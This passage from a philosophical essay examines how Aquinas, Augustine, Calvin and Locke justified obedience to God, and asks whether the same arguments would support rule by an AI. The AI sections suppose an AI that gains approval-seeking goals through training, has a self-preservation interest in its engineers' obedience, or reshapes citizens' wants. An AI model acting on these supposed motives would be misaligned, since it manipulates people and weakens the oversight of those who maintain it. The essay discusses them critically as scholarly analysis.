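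Aquinas would answer that God is also each person's own highest good. He compares the soul's subjection to God with the body's subjection to the soul, which perfects the body. If that is right, people who devote their lives to God give up nothing that ought to be their own, and have no reason to grieve as slaves do. But the defence now rests on a claim about what is good for human beings rather than on God's lack of needs, so people who disagree with Aquinas about the good life will disagree with this defence too.

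Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that God does not exploit those who serve him, not that anyone has a duty to obey him. A stranger does not acquire a right to give orders merely because he has nothing to gain from giving them.

### How far obedience goes

Aquinas derives the duty to obey God from a different claim, that God is the first mover of all wills and all natural things (*Summa Theologiae*, Second Part of the Second Part, question 104, in the 1920 translation on New Advent). Just as natural things follow God's motion by natural necessity, he says, wills ought to follow God's commands by "a kind of necessity of justice". This duty covers everything, even God's commands that Abraham kill his innocent son and that the Israelites take the Egyptians' property. Aquinas says neither command was unjust, because God is the author of life and death and owns all things.

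The replies depend on the claim that God made and owns everything, which needs a separate defense through the workmanship argument. They don't depend on God's having nothing to gain, since the sacrifice would have killed Isaac whether or not God profited from it.

People owe human superiors much less obedience than they owe God. A subject need not obey a command that conflicts with one from a higher authority, just as a Roman would disregard a proconsul to obey the emperor, and the emperor to obey God. A subject also need not obey commands outside the superior's area of authority. A general can command soldiers only about war, and a master can command a servant only about the servant's work. Aquinas quotes the Stoic philosopher Seneca's remark that slavery does not extend to the whole person, because the better part is exempt, and he holds that people need obey only God in the inner movements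 of the will.

Even in bodily matters, Aquinas limits the obedience that one person owes another. Because all human beings are equal by nature, nobody has to obey another person about keeping their own body alive or having children. Masters can't decide whether their servants marry, and parents can't decide it for their children. If a prince has usurped power or commands something unjust, his subjects have no duty to obey, except perhaps to avoid scandal or danger.

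### The master with the whip

Augustine's sermons also contain a harsher picture than his image of a fountain that gives water to anyone who drinks. *Is slavery integral to Augustine's theology?* (Smith, 2025) describes a homily on Psalm 123 in which people look to God as a slave being whipped looks at the master's hands, longing for a signal that the beating is over. "All your life on earth is your beating," Augustine tells his congregation. He says the whipping began with Adam and advises them to beg for mercy.

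A problem for the argument from self-sufficiency is that a master who needs nothing may still have reasons to hurt his slaves, even though he has no reason to steal their labour. In the passage where Augustine says that God uses people only for their advantage, he adds that because God is just, nobody can be evil with impunity.

God's self-sufficiency even removes a protection that slaves of human owners had. An owner who beat a slave to death lost valuable property, so he had some financial reason to stop. A God who needs nobody would lose nothing by destroying anyone, so people have only God's goodness to protect them.

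Augustine could say that God punishes people for their own good, as a surgeon cuts to heal. In *The City of God*, he says that God humbles the losers in war either to remove their sins or to punish them. Removing their sins might well benefit them, but this defence is harder to apply to punishment that is not meant to improve them. Augustine also believed in everlasting punishment, which leaves no time afterwards for the punished to be better. A follower of Aquinas could reply that a ruler of free people may direct them to the common good as well as their own, and that just punishment is part of the common good. That would show that God's punishments are not exploitative, but the punished might still have grounds for complaint.

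### Is freedom just wanting what God wants?

By Aquinas's definition, the subjects of a self-sufficient God are not slaves, but Augustine still called them slaves. When Jesus tells his disciples in John's Gospel that he no longer calls them slaves but friends, Augustine comments that a good slave can be both a slave and a friend. Smith explains that salvation means being bought by a better master, not being set free. Benjamins (2021), in *Slavery, Redemption, and Manumission as Structural Metaphors in Augustine's Theology*, argues that Roman law on slavery and freedom shaped these metaphors throughout. Augustine therefore needs a sense of "free" that can apply to someone a good master owns.

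Critics may suspect that Augustine reaches this conclusion by changing the definition of freedom. Most people think that someone is free if nobody else controls their choices, but Augustine seems to mean that people are free if they want what is good. Serving God is then freedom by definition and disobedience is slavery, whatever the people involved think. Isaiah Berlin warned in a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*, that accounts of freedom like this let rulers bully people in the name of those people's "real" selves.

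Augustine's own career gives the critics some evidence. He came to defend using force to bring the Donatists, a rival church in North Africa, into the Catholic Church. According to a review of Alimi's book, also titled *Slaves of God* (2025), Alimi links this defence to Augustine's view that masters who forcibly converted their slaves could lead them to eternal freedom, which was supposed to be worth the temporary loss of freedom.

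Augustine accepts that freedom in the ordinary sense exists, but he also uses the word in a second sense when he describes a wicked man as free with respect to other people and a slave to his own desires. It is natural to say that a heavy drinker who hates his drinking becomes freer when he recovers, even if he lives alone and nobody tells him what to do. Augustine can reasonably say that serving God gives people this second kind of freedom. He also thinks that serving God doesn't humiliate them, since the fault it cures is pride. Keys, in *Pride, Politics, and Humility in Augustine's City of God*, describes humility, as Augustine defends it, as ennobling rather than humiliating.

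The reply shows that serving God could increase inner freedom, but not that it leaves freedom in the ordinary sense intact. A recovered drinker whose doctor could lock him up at will would still be at the doctor's mercy. Republican theorists make the same complaint about all benevolent masters. Augustine's best answer is probably that God helps people from within without overriding them. Aquinas likewise held that God moves every will and yet leaves human beings to choose by their own counsel, and Calvin later put great weight on willing obedience. It is hard to say whether anyone could move a will without overriding it, but bishops and magistrates don't have that power, so Augustine should have concluded that they could not free the Donatists by fining them.

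### Could an AI have nothing to gain?

An AI wouldn't have to be self-sufficient to meet Aquinas's description of someone who rules free people. Human governors need food, draw salaries and like their jobs, and Aquinas still thought they could direct people to the common good. A superior artificial ruler is well disposed to people by definition, so it could presumably do so too. But its good intentions could conflict with its needs, which can't happen with God if classical theism is true, because God has no needs.

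An artificial ruler would run on electricity and computer chips, which people also want for other purposes. In a power shortage, it would have to decide whether to cut the supply to a town or to its own data centres. It might sincerely conclude that everybody would suffer if it ran more slowly. Officials often make similar claims about their own budgets, and sometimes they are right, but sensible governments don't let them decide alone.

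An artificial ruler's goals would also come from training, and developers may not get exactly the goals they intend. Suppose they tried to train an AI to care about people's welfare and instead got one that cared about people's approval. It would behave very well as long as serving people's welfare also won their approval. But unlike Augustine's God, who gains nothing from praise, it would have a use for people as a source of approval, and a motive to make them easier to please.

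The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can do little towards the goal once it is switched off. If so, even a benevolent AI would have some interest in its subjects' continued obedience, including that of the engineers who maintain it. Augustine told God that God's power would be no less without his help, whereas an AI would depend on its engineers.

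A machine without feelings may be even less capable of exploitation than a human governor, because nothing is good or bad for it and so it can't gain anything. But it could still treat people badly. A scheduling program can work a warehouse's staff to exhaustion in pursuit of a badly chosen target, even if nobody profits from it. Theologians could infer good treatment from God's lack of needs only because they already believed that God was good. A machine without needs would still pursue whatever goal its training produced.

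Most of Aquinas's limits on obedience would also apply to an AI ruler. He bases the limit on commands about marriage and children on the natural equality of human beings, so a defender of AI rule might claim an exception. But he holds that only God may command the inner will. This limit would matter more under an AI than it did under a medieval lord, who could order a servant to work but had little idea what the servant wanted. An AI that talked to every citizen every day might learn to change what they wanted, and they would then obey it as willingly as Augustine thought people should obey God.

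## How did Calvin defend obedience to a will that no one may question?

Augustine thought that people could obey God without misgivings because God cannot be wrong. John Calvin, the sixteenth-century French reformer who led the Protestant church in Geneva, held the same view even about damnation, where it is hardest to believe. He taught that God decided before anyone was born who would be saved or damned, that God owes nobody an explanation, and that believers should obey this God gladly.

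In Book 3 of his main work, the *Institutes of the Christian Religion*, Calvin begins his case for obedience with the claim that we belong to God. "We are not our own," he writes, so God's wisdom and will should rule what we do, rather than our own reason and will. He thinks people destroy themselves most surely by obeying themselves and are safe only if they follow God wherever he leads. Philosophers put reason in charge of a person's life, but Calvin says it should give way to the Holy Spirit.

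Calvin goes further than Augustine, who thought that people who serve God regain control of their own desires. Calvin wants them to hand that control over to God. In Raz's account of authority, a command can replace some of a person's own reasons within limits, but Calvin sets no obvious limit. He still wants people to think, because he believes God gave them foresight and expects them to use it. In Book 1, he mocks those who refuse to avoid a road full of robbers on the grounds that God has already fixed the hour of their death.

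### The charge that God is a tyrant

This teaching is hardest to defend when it comes to predestination. Calvin's critics objected that destroying people who had not yet done anything wrong "more resembles the caprice of a tyrant than the legal sentence of a judge". One of Calvin's answers, in Book 3, chapter 23, is that God owes people nothing because they are all sinners, so he may spare some and condemn others, just as a creditor may forgive one debt and collect another.

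The critics then ask who made them sinners. Calvin concedes that God ordained Adam's fall, and with it the ruin of Adam's descendants, including infants. He calls this decree "dreadful". The concession badly weakens his comparison, because a creditor who had arranged for people to fall into debt could hardly claim to be merely collecting what they owed.

Calvin first answers the critics by appealing to God's will, and he returns to this answer when they press him. He calls God's will the highest rule of righteousness and says people must regard whatever God wills as righteous "by the mere fact of his willing it". He argues that anyone who asks why God willed it is looking for something higher than God's will, and nothing is higher. Yet in the same section Calvin denies that God is lawless. He cites Plato's view that people need laws because they have unruly desires. Calvin reasons that God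 is "a law to himself" because he has no such desires.

Calvin could mean that justice is whatever God wills. In that case, people could not infer from God's justice how God will treat them, since the opposite treatment would also be just if God willed it. Or he could mean that God's nature is just, so if God wills something, that is conclusive evidence that it is right. The second interpretation fits better with the rest of the chapter. Calvin asks how the judge of the world could do anything unrighteous, which would be a strange question if nothing God did could count as unrighteous.

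Francis Turretin, a later theologian in Geneva, made the point explicit. He held that people can look no higher than God's will for justice, but that God's will itself follows God's holy nature (Choy, 2001, *Calvin and the Classical Definition of Absolute Power*).

Calvin is less clear about whether God has reasons. He tells the critics to stop looking for a reason that doesn't exist, but in Book 1 of the *Institutes* he says that God has hidden reasons. He compares human affairs to a storm in which everything seems confused to the people below, though the sky above the clouds is calm. He probably means that nothing outside God causes God's will, but that God's own wisdom directs it.

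### Absolute and ordained power

When Calvin denied that God was lawless, he was attacking the medieval idea of God's absolute power. The idea began as an answer to whether God could have acted differently. According to Seals (2025) in *Reformulating Redemption*, Peter Abelard said no, hoping to protect God's goodness, while Peter Lombard replied that God can do many things he doesn't will to do. Later theologians called everything God could do his absolute power, and what he has actually decided to do his ordained power. Oakley, in *The Absolute and Ordained Power of God and King*, quotes a description of this distinction as a "yes and no" answer to the original question.

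In Aquinas's version, God could have made a different world but will never depart from what he has foreseen and decided. Even miracles belong to ordained power, because God planned them. Absolute power then refers only to what God could have done but chose not to do.

Church lawyers gave the term "absolute power" a more alarming meaning, a ruler's power to set aside established law. The thirteenth-century lawyer Hostiensis held that a pope could use his absolute power, but not his ordained power, to release a monk from his vows. Choy reports that the theologian John Duns Scotus brought this legal meaning into theology and applied it to God as well as to human rulers, although Seals thinks it is unclear whether Scotus endorsed it.

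Theologians also speculated more and more about what God could do. William of Ockham suggested that God could have become incarnate as an ass, and Pierre d'Ailly argued that God could directly deceive people. According to Gabriel Biel and John Major, God could even cause people to hate him.

Calvin objected that a lawless God would resemble a bad prince. In a sermon on Job, he says Job went wrong by imagining God as a prince who does as he likes and will not listen to reason. If the lawyers did supply the idea, a human ruler was the model for the lawless God, much as the Roman emperor may have been the model for Lactantius's divine master.

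Calvin also thought that God's power could not be separated from his justice. It would be easier, he wrote, to separate the sun's light from its heat. In *Calvin and the Scholastic Definition of Absolute Power*, De Moor, a later defender of Calvin, quotes the medieval writer Armandus de Bellovisu, who defined ordained power as power regulated by some attribute, such as righteousness, wisdom or mercy. De Moor infers from this definition that God could use absolute power without being just, wise or merciful, which is the possibility that worried Calvin.

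Scholars disagree about how much of the distinction Calvin rejected. Seals reports that David Steinmetz thinks he rejected all of it, while Paul Helm thinks he rejected only its abuse. Seals and Choy favour a view like Helm's. Calvin's own writings support both readings. In one passage on providence he condemns the thought that God could do more than he has done, and in another he marvels at how many things God can do but does not will. But he consistently denies that God could act unjustly. Many of his successors went back to using "absolute power" in Aquinas's harmless sense.

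### What promises do instead

Calvin wanted people to rely on what God has said instead of asking what God might do. In the Book of Genesis, Sarah laughs when she hears that she will have a son in old age. Commenting on this, Calvin says that God's word should go ahead of people like a lamp, and that nothing is more absurd than asking what God can do while ignoring what he has declared. God's power then gives people reason to be confident that he can do what he has promised.

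The *Institutes* lists many such promises, including that God will sustain those who cast their burdens on him and that he has counted the hairs on their heads. Calvin also distinguishes God's published law from his secret plan for governing the world. He argues that people must obey the law and not try to guess the plan. A murderer can't excuse himself by saying that God had planned his victim's death, because God "requires of us nothing but what he enjoins".

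In his sermons on Job, Calvin adds that God has a higher, secret justice, next to which even the righteousness of angels is like smoke. But he says God will not use it to condemn anyone, since the published law is enough for that. Under Calvin's God, people therefore have a protection that those living under secret laws lack. They know what God demands of them, even though they don't know why he lets their harvest fail.

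But it doesn't protect them from the decree itself. God's promises of special care are for believers, and Calvin says that nobody knows which other people God has chosen. Someone who doubts that God has chosen them can't settle the matter just by reading the promises.

### Children and servants

Calvin's account of how believers obey is much gentler than his account of the decree. In the chapter published by White Horse Inn as *Of Christian Liberty*, he says that God's law demands perfect love, which nobody achieves. People who think God will judge them by it are constantly afraid, so they don't obey willingly. He compares them to servants who dare not face their master until they have done the exact amount of work set for the day. Children, by contrast, bring their parents half-finished or flawed work and trust them to welcome it. Believers can do the same with God because he has adopted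 them.

The translation in Credolib's *Institutes of the Christian Religion* uses "slaves" instead of "servants", which makes the contrast with Augustine clearer. Augustine's good slave could become his master's friend while remaining a slave, whereas Calvin's believer still serves, but as a son or daughter whose work nobody measures.

Calvin adds that believers may do as they like in matters that God has neither commanded nor forbidden, such as food, clothes and holidays. He warns that a man who wonders whether he may sleep in linen sheets will soon have doubts about hemp, and will end up thinking it a crime to step on a straw. Although Calvin thinks every part of life belongs to God, he doesn't think God has issued an order about every part.

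This is a good answer to the worry that serving God is degrading, at least for the people God adopts. But God adopts some and passes over others by the same decree, and Calvin says merit plays no part in it. In *Calvin on Secret Providence*, he replies to a critic who accused him of teaching that God created most of the world for destruction. If God did create most people for destruction, he is an indulgent father only to a minority.

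### Obeying kings

Calvin didn't let human rulers claim to be beyond question as God is. In the last chapter of the *Institutes* (Christian Classics Ethereal Library edition), he teaches that rulers hold power from God, so people must obey bad princes as well as good ones, however they came to power. His main example is Nebuchadnezzar, the Babylonian king who stormed Jerusalem. God still ordered the surrounding nations to serve him. Subjects should honour the office even when the man in it is a savage. Private people who suffer under him may pray for help and reflect on their own sins, but they may not rebel.

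However, Calvin holds that some officials have a duty to restrain kings. He mentions the ephors of Sparta and the tribunes of Rome, and suggests that the assemblies of the three estates may have the same role in the kingdoms of his day. He says these officials betray the people's liberty, which God has appointed them to guard, if they ignore a king's abuses.

Calvin held that no one, whether an official or a private person, may obey a king against God. Daniel did no wrong in defying a royal decree, because the king had exceeded his limits and so cancelled his own power. The Israelites were wrong to follow King Jeroboam in worshipping a golden calf. Subjects must therefore judge a king's orders against God's law, although they may not judge God's decisions.

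### The reply from within the tradition

Critics continued to make the charge of tyranny after Calvin's death. In the seventeenth century, Moses Amyraut wrote *A Defense of the Doctrine of John Calvin* against an anonymous book on the decree of damnation. Calvin's successors in the Reformed tradition have usually replied, as he did, that God's power is never separate from God's justice.

*Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a paper for the American Academy of Religion, examines the charge using recent political theories of domination. It argues that Reformed thinkers disagree about God's freedom, and therefore about human freedom and just politics, partly because some pictures of God's rule threaten domination and encourage domineering politics. It also identifies a strand of Reformed thought whose proponents are chiefly concerned with non-domination and want to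 remove domination from the tradition's theology.

This shows that someone can object to a tyrannical God without leaving the Reformed tradition. But anyone who wants to remove domination from the tradition must think it contains some, and the paper itself calls the problem systematic. Calvin's own teaching seems to support both sides. His insistence on promises and on magistrates who restrain kings fits the non-dominating strand, but his refusal to let anyone call God to account does not. A God who cannot will injustice is limited only by his own nature, and Pettit would want God's subjects to have some control over that limit.

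### Could people trust an AI whose reasons they cannot follow?

Calvin is right that a much wiser mind would sometimes have reasons that people couldn't follow, so a baffling decision doesn't prove that a ruler is either bad or wise. Strong chess players trust computer moves they can't at first explain because everyone can see who wins. The results of public decisions are rarely so clear. If an AI closed half a country's hospitals for reasons too complicated to explain, people might not be able to tell for years whether the plan was brilliant or a serious blunder. They would need grounds for trusting the AI other than the decisions they couldn't understand.

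Believers, in Calvin's account, rely above all on God's character. They believe that God's power cannot exist without his justice, but an AI could be powerful without being just. Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If he is right, nothing in an AI's nature would ensure that it was just, and it could have the power unregulated by justice that Calvin thought it blasphemous to attribute to God.

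The superior artificial ruler is well disposed by definition, but its citizens could not take that for granted. They would have to rely on its past conduct, on tests, and on what engineers could learn by examining how it worked. Such evidence might justify a great deal of trust, as it does with a surgeon, but it would not justify treating the AI's decision as proof that the decision was right. If a trusted AI ordered something monstrous, people should conclude that it had probably gone wrong, a conclusion Calvin never allows about God.

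An AI could offer a better counterpart to God's promises by publishing its laws and promising never to punish anyone under secret ones. Some of its promises might also be easier to check than God's. Calvin tells believers that everything will turn out for their good, and no disaster could disprove this, since good might still come of it. But if an AI promised never to cut off a hospital's electricity, anybody could see it break that promise.

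If a court could force the AI to keep a promise, the AI would not have the final say. If nobody could, the promise would be only as reliable as the AI's character, which people were already unsure about. Engineers might instead build the AI so that it couldn't break certain promises, but then people would have to trust whoever could rebuild it. They would also have to watch for Hostiensis's move, in which a ruler ordinarily keeps the law but claims a further power to set it aside.

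Adoption is the hardest of the three for an AI to copy. An AI could be lenient about late tax returns and badly completed forms, but it would also be unusually well equipped to act like Calvin's other master, because it could measure everyone's work to the minute. For Calvin, adoption also made believers heirs to God's kingdom by a decree that could never change, whereas an AI's next version might stop being lenient. Citizens might not want an AI to treat them as its children, particularly if they could never become independent.

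An AI ruler might be better compared to Calvin's kings than to his God. Calvin demands obedience to whoever holds public power, whatever their character and however they got it. He was thinking of human rulers, but a follower could argue that people should obey an AI in office as the nations had to obey Nebuchadnezzar. They would still have to refuse any order that conflicted with God's law, and any magistrates appointed to restrain rulers would have to restrain this one. Those magistrates would have no power to do so if the AI had the final say on public decisions.

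## Does making people give their maker a right to rule them?

Aquinas excused God's command to kill Isaac by saying that God owns all things, and Calvin began his case for obedience with the claim that people do not belong to themselves. John Locke argued that God owns people because he made them.

Locke makes the workmanship argument in section 6 of the *Second Treatise*. He says that people are servants of one master, who sent them into the world on his own business, and that "they are his Property, whose Workmanship they are". He concludes that nobody may destroy what belongs to God without God's permission. That forbids murder, and also suicide, because people have the use of their lives but don't own them outright.

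In section 23, Locke argues that people can't sell themselves into slavery, by which he means a condition in which a master may kill them at any time. Nobody has the right to end his own life, and "No body can give more Power than he has himself". *Self-Ownership and Despotism* (Olsthoorn 2020) argues that Locke considers self-enslavement impossible rather than morally forbidden. If a tenant "sells" the house he rents, the buyer gets nothing, because the tenant doesn't own it. Locke concludes that, for the same reason, a nation can't give an absolute monarch power over its members' lives, even if everyone votes for it.

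God's ownership therefore protects people from human masters and rules out voluntary slavery, but God can also allow slavery as a punishment. Locke thinks that an unjust aggressor forfeits his life and that the victim may enslave him. On Olsthoorn's reading, God can authorise this because God owns the aggressor's life.

Locke had earlier given a different argument, based on God's "right of creation", in his *Essays on the Law of Nature* (about 1663–64). He argued that God made people out of nothing and could reduce them to nothing again, so they are subject to God "in perfect justice and by utmost necessity". They owe God their bodies, souls and lives, and ought to live as God wills. Olsthoorn notes that Locke here gives God a right to govern people but doesn't yet say that God owns them, and that their duty to serve God might be only one of gratitude.

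Gratitude would be a weak basis for a right to rule. In *Divine authority as divine parenthood*, Hadsell borrows an example from Mark Murphy in which a man's friend saves his life. Gratitude might require him to give her his baseball cards, but they aren't hers until he does. Similarly, people who refuse to obey the God who made them might be ungrateful without yet being under God's authority. Ownership seems to avoid this problem, since owners don't need anyone to give them what is already theirs.

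### Why fathers are not makers

Locke also needed an answer to Robert Filmer, whose *Patriarcha* was published in 1680, long after Filmer's death. In *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke reduces Filmer's system to two claims, that all government is absolute monarchy and that no man is born free. Filmer thought that Adam had absolute power over his children and that kings had inherited it. In his view, a son, a subject and a slave were originally the same thing.

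Filmer quoted the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius for support. Grotius had written that parents acquire rights over their children by begetting them, but he thought these rights shrank as the children grew up. Franklin-Hall (2012) writes in *Creation and Authority* that later philosophers found the claim about begetting puzzling, because Grotius otherwise held that people acquire rights over others only through consent or wrongdoing. Thomas Hobbes complained that writers treated it as self-evident that "what I have generated is mine".

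Filmer also claimed that God rules mankind by right of fatherhood. This was awkward for Locke, who wanted to say that God rules people because God made them, but to deny that fathers rule their children because they made them.

Locke first replies that giving someone a thing doesn't always carry a right to take it back. He then argues that fathers don't really give life. Anatomists spend their careers dissecting bodies and still can't explain the workings of many parts, so a father who ploughs fields for a living can hardly claim to have designed a body. Locke challenges anyone who thinks he made his child to list the parts, explain their uses and say when the child's soul arrived. If the child falls ill, he writes, "let him, when it is out of order, mend it" (*Two Treatises of Government*, Global Grey edition).

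Locke adds that nobody could make a human being without designing it, and that most fathers aren't thinking about making a child when they conceive one. Even parents who plan a child are only "the occasions" of its existence. They do little more to make it than Deucalion and his wife did to make people in the Greek myth, where the couple repopulated the world by throwing stones over their shoulders. God, by contrast, "is king, because he is indeed maker of us all".

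Locke also argues that even if making a child did give absolute power over it, the mother would have at least an equal share, since she nourishes the child in her own body. Filmer could not then use that power to justify rule by a single monarch, because it would belong to both parents.

A special origin does not entitle a creature to rule either. Filmer said that Adam was a king from his creation. Comegna's *How could humanity be fruitful and multiply if they are all slaves* reprints Locke's answer that God had made the lion earlier and by the same power, so the lion would have a title as good as Adam's, and older.

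Locke still thinks parents have authority, but he derives it from what children need. In sections 55 to 59 of the *Second Treatise*, he says that children are born to equality but not yet in it. They can't understand the law they are supposed to live under, so somebody has to govern them until they can, and after that they are as free as their parents. A foster-father who brings up an abandoned child has as much authority as a natural father, and a natural father loses his authority if he stops caring for his child. Franklin-Hall describes parental power in Locke's account as an office held for the child's good.

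The philosopher Robert Nozick thought Locke's second reply badly undermined his own theory of property. Locke argued that people come to own things by working on them. If ownership also requires understanding the whole process, a farmer doesn't own the trees he plants, since he doesn't know how a seed becomes a tree. But without that requirement, parents seem to own their children. Susan Moller Okin, another critic, observed that mothers make children from a tiny amount of material that is abundant and otherwise useless, so nobody else could have a claim to it.

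Franklin-Hall defends Locke by distinguishing producing from creating. Farmers and parents produce things by rearranging what already exists, and the law of nature settles what rights this gives them. God creates things from nothing and decides their natures and purposes, and those purposes determine the law of nature. On this reading, when Locke calls people God's property, he means that only their creator has an unlimited right to decide how they should be treated. Farmers don't have that right even over their crops, which they may use only as God intended.

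This makes Locke consistent, but his argument now relies on the idea that a creator's purposes bind the creature, instead of the ordinary rule that makers own what they make. Someone outside Locke's religion could have accepted that rule easily.

### How can people own themselves if God owns them?

Locke says in the same book that "every Man has a Property in his own Person", which seems to contradict the claim that God owns everybody. Michael Zuckert concluded that Locke dropped God's ownership as the book went on. A more popular solution is that people are like God's tenants, who may use themselves but don't own themselves outright. But Locke also calls each man "absolute Lord of his own Person", which would not be true of a tenant.

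Olsthoorn argues that, for Locke, God owns people's lives, while people own their "persons". By this Locke means roughly their legal independence, which a free man had under Roman law and a slave lacked. People may dispose of their persons as they please by placing themselves under someone's authority, for example by joining a state or taking a job. But they can't give anyone the power to kill them at will, because their lives belong to God.

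On this account, "not even God" has an original property right in anybody's person. God may end people's lives and judge their behavior, but can't marry them off or assign them to a government. If so, a maker's ownership falls far short of a right to rule, and God's right to judge people must come from somewhere else. Locke would probably not go this far, though. In section 4 of the *Second Treatise*, he allows that God could set one person over others by a clear declaration, which sounds very much like assigning them to a government.

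Layman (2024), in *Man's Propriety in the Creatures*, offers a simpler solution. Layman reads Locke as treating property as a claim against particular others, which forbids them to interfere with a thing without the owner's permission. Two owners can have the same kind of right in the same thing if they hold it against different parties. A girl can forbid her brothers, but not her parents, to touch her bicycle. Similarly, God's claim to each person holds against everyone, including that person, while a person's claim to himself or herself holds only against other people.

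That last restriction did no harm when people had only other humans to deal with. But if people's property in themselves holds only against other humans, it doesn't protect them from an AI. Locke would answer that God's claim holds against all agents, and that an AI that took over people's lives would be trespassing on God's property. People who don't believe in God would need to say that self-ownership holds against any agent capable of violating it, which seems reasonable but isn't in Locke's text.

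### Testing the principle

Hadsell thinks the workmanship argument fails even if God does own people. He quotes an earlier article by Layman, which says God's ownership implies only that others may not take people from God or stop him from doing as he likes with them. Owning a table, for example, lets the owner keep other people away from it but doesn't give the table a duty to obey.

This objection may need qualifying, because owners can create duties for people who use their property. If someone lends a car and tells the borrower not to take it on the motorway, the borrower has a duty that he didn't have before. If people's lives are on loan from God, God could presumably set the terms of the loan. Ownership would then give God some practical authority after all.

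It is harder to show that making a person gives anyone ownership of them. Locke told Filmer that a gift can't always be taken back. He might reply that fathers contribute very little to a child's existence and God contributes everything. But the size of the contribution doesn't seem to matter in other cases. If a woman designs and builds a house and gives it to a friend, it belongs to the friend as fully as if she had bought it for them. Nobody can lend what they don't already own, so Locke can't explain God's ownership by saying that God only lent people their lives.

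People accept that carpenters own their tables partly because tables have no lives of their own to lead. Locke agrees that having a life of one's own matters between human beings, whom he thinks God did not make for one another's use. He then needs to explain why a person can belong to God but not to another person. If the reason is that God ranks higher than people, the argument depends on God's rank as well as on his having made them.

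The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Hadsell quotes, asks readers to suppose that Satan had created them. He thinks they would obviously have no duty to obey Satan's will in all things. A theist can reply that Satan couldn't have created them, since Aquinas held that only God can create from nothing. That may be true, but Huemer is asking what would follow if Satan had. If Satan had designed people to enjoy cruelty, very few would conclude that they had a duty to be cruel. A creator's purposes seem to bind people only if those purposes are good. If so, much of the authority that Locke attributed to the act of creation comes from the creator's goodness.

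### God as a parent

Hadsell tries to derive God's authority from creation without using ownership. He starts from Kant's remark that parents bring a child into the world without its consent and therefore owe it a tolerable life. In the same way, a driver who injures a pedestrian has a duty to help that pedestrian in particular. Because children are so vulnerable, parents have heavy duties, and they need authority to carry them out. They couldn't look after a small child without the right to choose its meals or take it to a doctor.

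Hadsell then applies this to God. God caused people to exist with a deep need that only a relationship with God can satisfy, and so has a duty to offer them one. But God is holy and they aren't, so God first has to make them holy. Hadsell thinks this takes a moral education, because simply changing people would override their wills. A moral education requires commands that people have a duty to obey, so God must have the authority to give those commands.

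Classical theists may object that God can't have duties to anyone. Hadsell offers them a version in which God has a duty only to himself, to act in keeping with his loving character.

Hadsell's account has one clear advantage over Locke's. An owner may do many things with his property, but a parent has only the authority that the task of a parent requires. If God has authority only to make people holy, a command to do something vile would have no authority. Aquinas had to explain why Abraham was obliged to sacrifice Isaac, whereas Hadsell can say that God could never rightfully order anything abhorrent.

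The argument is weakest where it moves from the duty to the authority. In the accident example, the driver has to help the pedestrian, and perhaps visit the hospital, but doesn't gain a right to give the pedestrian orders. Parents have that right only because small children can't yet run their own lives.

Swan objects that parental authority doesn't last into adulthood. Hadsell had replied to Locke that parents' duties may last for life because the risks they imposed by having a child last that long. Swan agrees about the duties but denies that the right to command lasts as long. If grown children still defer to their parents, the arrangement continues only while the children accept it.

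The two also disagree about a rebel who tells God that she doesn't want to be holy. Hadsell answers that in her heart of hearts she longs for union with God, and that God keeps authority over her as a parent does over a very disobedient child. Swan is willing to grant the longing. The rebel may be foolish and self-deceived, but competent adults often are, and it doesn't give anyone else the standing to oblige them to live differently. (He thinks that God acquires authority over adults by agreement.)

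Parental authority ends when a child can manage her own life, even if her parents will always be much cleverer than she is, and Swan seems right that ordinary adults can manage theirs. Hadsell could reply that nobody is an adult next to God, who is presumably further above any adult than an adult is above a toddler, but parental authority has never depended on the size of the gap between parent and child. His best reply is that nobody can become holy without God's commands. Someone who accepts that will find his argument fairly persuasive.

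### People made the machine

Locke argued that God has authority over people because he made them. A superior artificial ruler can't claim authority on that basis, because it didn't make people. If the argument applies to AI at all, it gives the engineers authority over the AI they made.

By Locke's tests, the engineers would fall somewhere between a father and God. They intend to build an AI and spend years planning it, while Locke would say that most fathers don't intend or plan their children. But the engineers train the system instead of assembling it part by part. They can count its internal numbers but can't say what most of them are for, and when it misbehaves they can't always find the fault or fix it.

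Even if the engineers or the public owned the AI, being property wouldn't necessarily prevent it from governing. Many of the Ottoman Empire's grand viziers were legally slaves of the sultan, yet they gave orders to free people on his authority. If an AI governed in this way, its owners would really be ruling through it. A superior artificial ruler can't be a means for its owners to rule, so it would need its own right to rule.

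Locke's foster-father offers a more promising precedent, since his authority comes from caring for a child and not from making it. An AI that brought up orphans might have parental authority over them by Locke's standard. But it would lose that authority when they grew up, and it would never have had any over adults it had not raised.

A defender of AI rule might say that adults could come to depend on an AI almost as children depend on their parents. If it ran the hospitals, the farms and the power stations, people might be unable to survive without it. It would then owe them a great deal of care, because it had made them so vulnerable. But if their dependence also gave it a right to command them, a ruler could gain authority by making people helpless. Parental authority doesn't have this problem, because children were never independent and a good upbringing is supposed to end their dependence.

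A parent may order one daughter to finish her homework at the kitchen table and leave her more reliable sister to do as she likes, but Swan thinks that adults should live under general rules that they have had a chance to consider. Human governments have mostly had to use general rules because no official could know what would be good for each of several million citizens. An AI that knew every citizen well could give each of them separate orders, and might sincerely regard this as better government.

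### Bowing to one's own work

The Bible has a much older objection to submitting to something people made. In Isaiah 44, a carpenter cuts down a tree and burns half of it to warm himself and roast his dinner. He carves the rest into a god, bows down to it and begs it to save him. He never thinks to ask whether he is holding a lie in his right hand. Psalm 115 mocks idols of silver and gold because they have mouths but can't speak and eyes but can't see, and adds that their makers will become like them.

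Some of this mockery doesn't apply to an AI, which can answer questions and describe a photograph. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial intelligence, quotes the psalm and warns that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. The note still calls it idolatry to put something people have made in God's place, and says that those who do so end up worshipping humanity and becoming enslaved to their own work.

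The note is about worship, but people can obey something without worshipping it. Human beings wrote every constitution in force today, and citizens usually obey them without worshipping them. So the fact that people made an AI doesn't show that they could never have a duty to obey it. The objection does count against anyone who regards an AI as an ultimate authority, as Calvin regarded God. An engineer who treated an AI's decisions as beyond question would be overlooking that people made it, much as Isaiah's carpenter worships a god he knows he made himself.

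*Antiqua et nova* also describes AI as a pale reflection of humanity, since people design it, train it on what they have written and keep it running. This is a good reason not to confuse AI with a creator, but it doesn't show that an AI must be less capable than its makers, just as learning chess from a parent doesn't prevent a child from becoming the better player.

### Would an AI own the persons it made?

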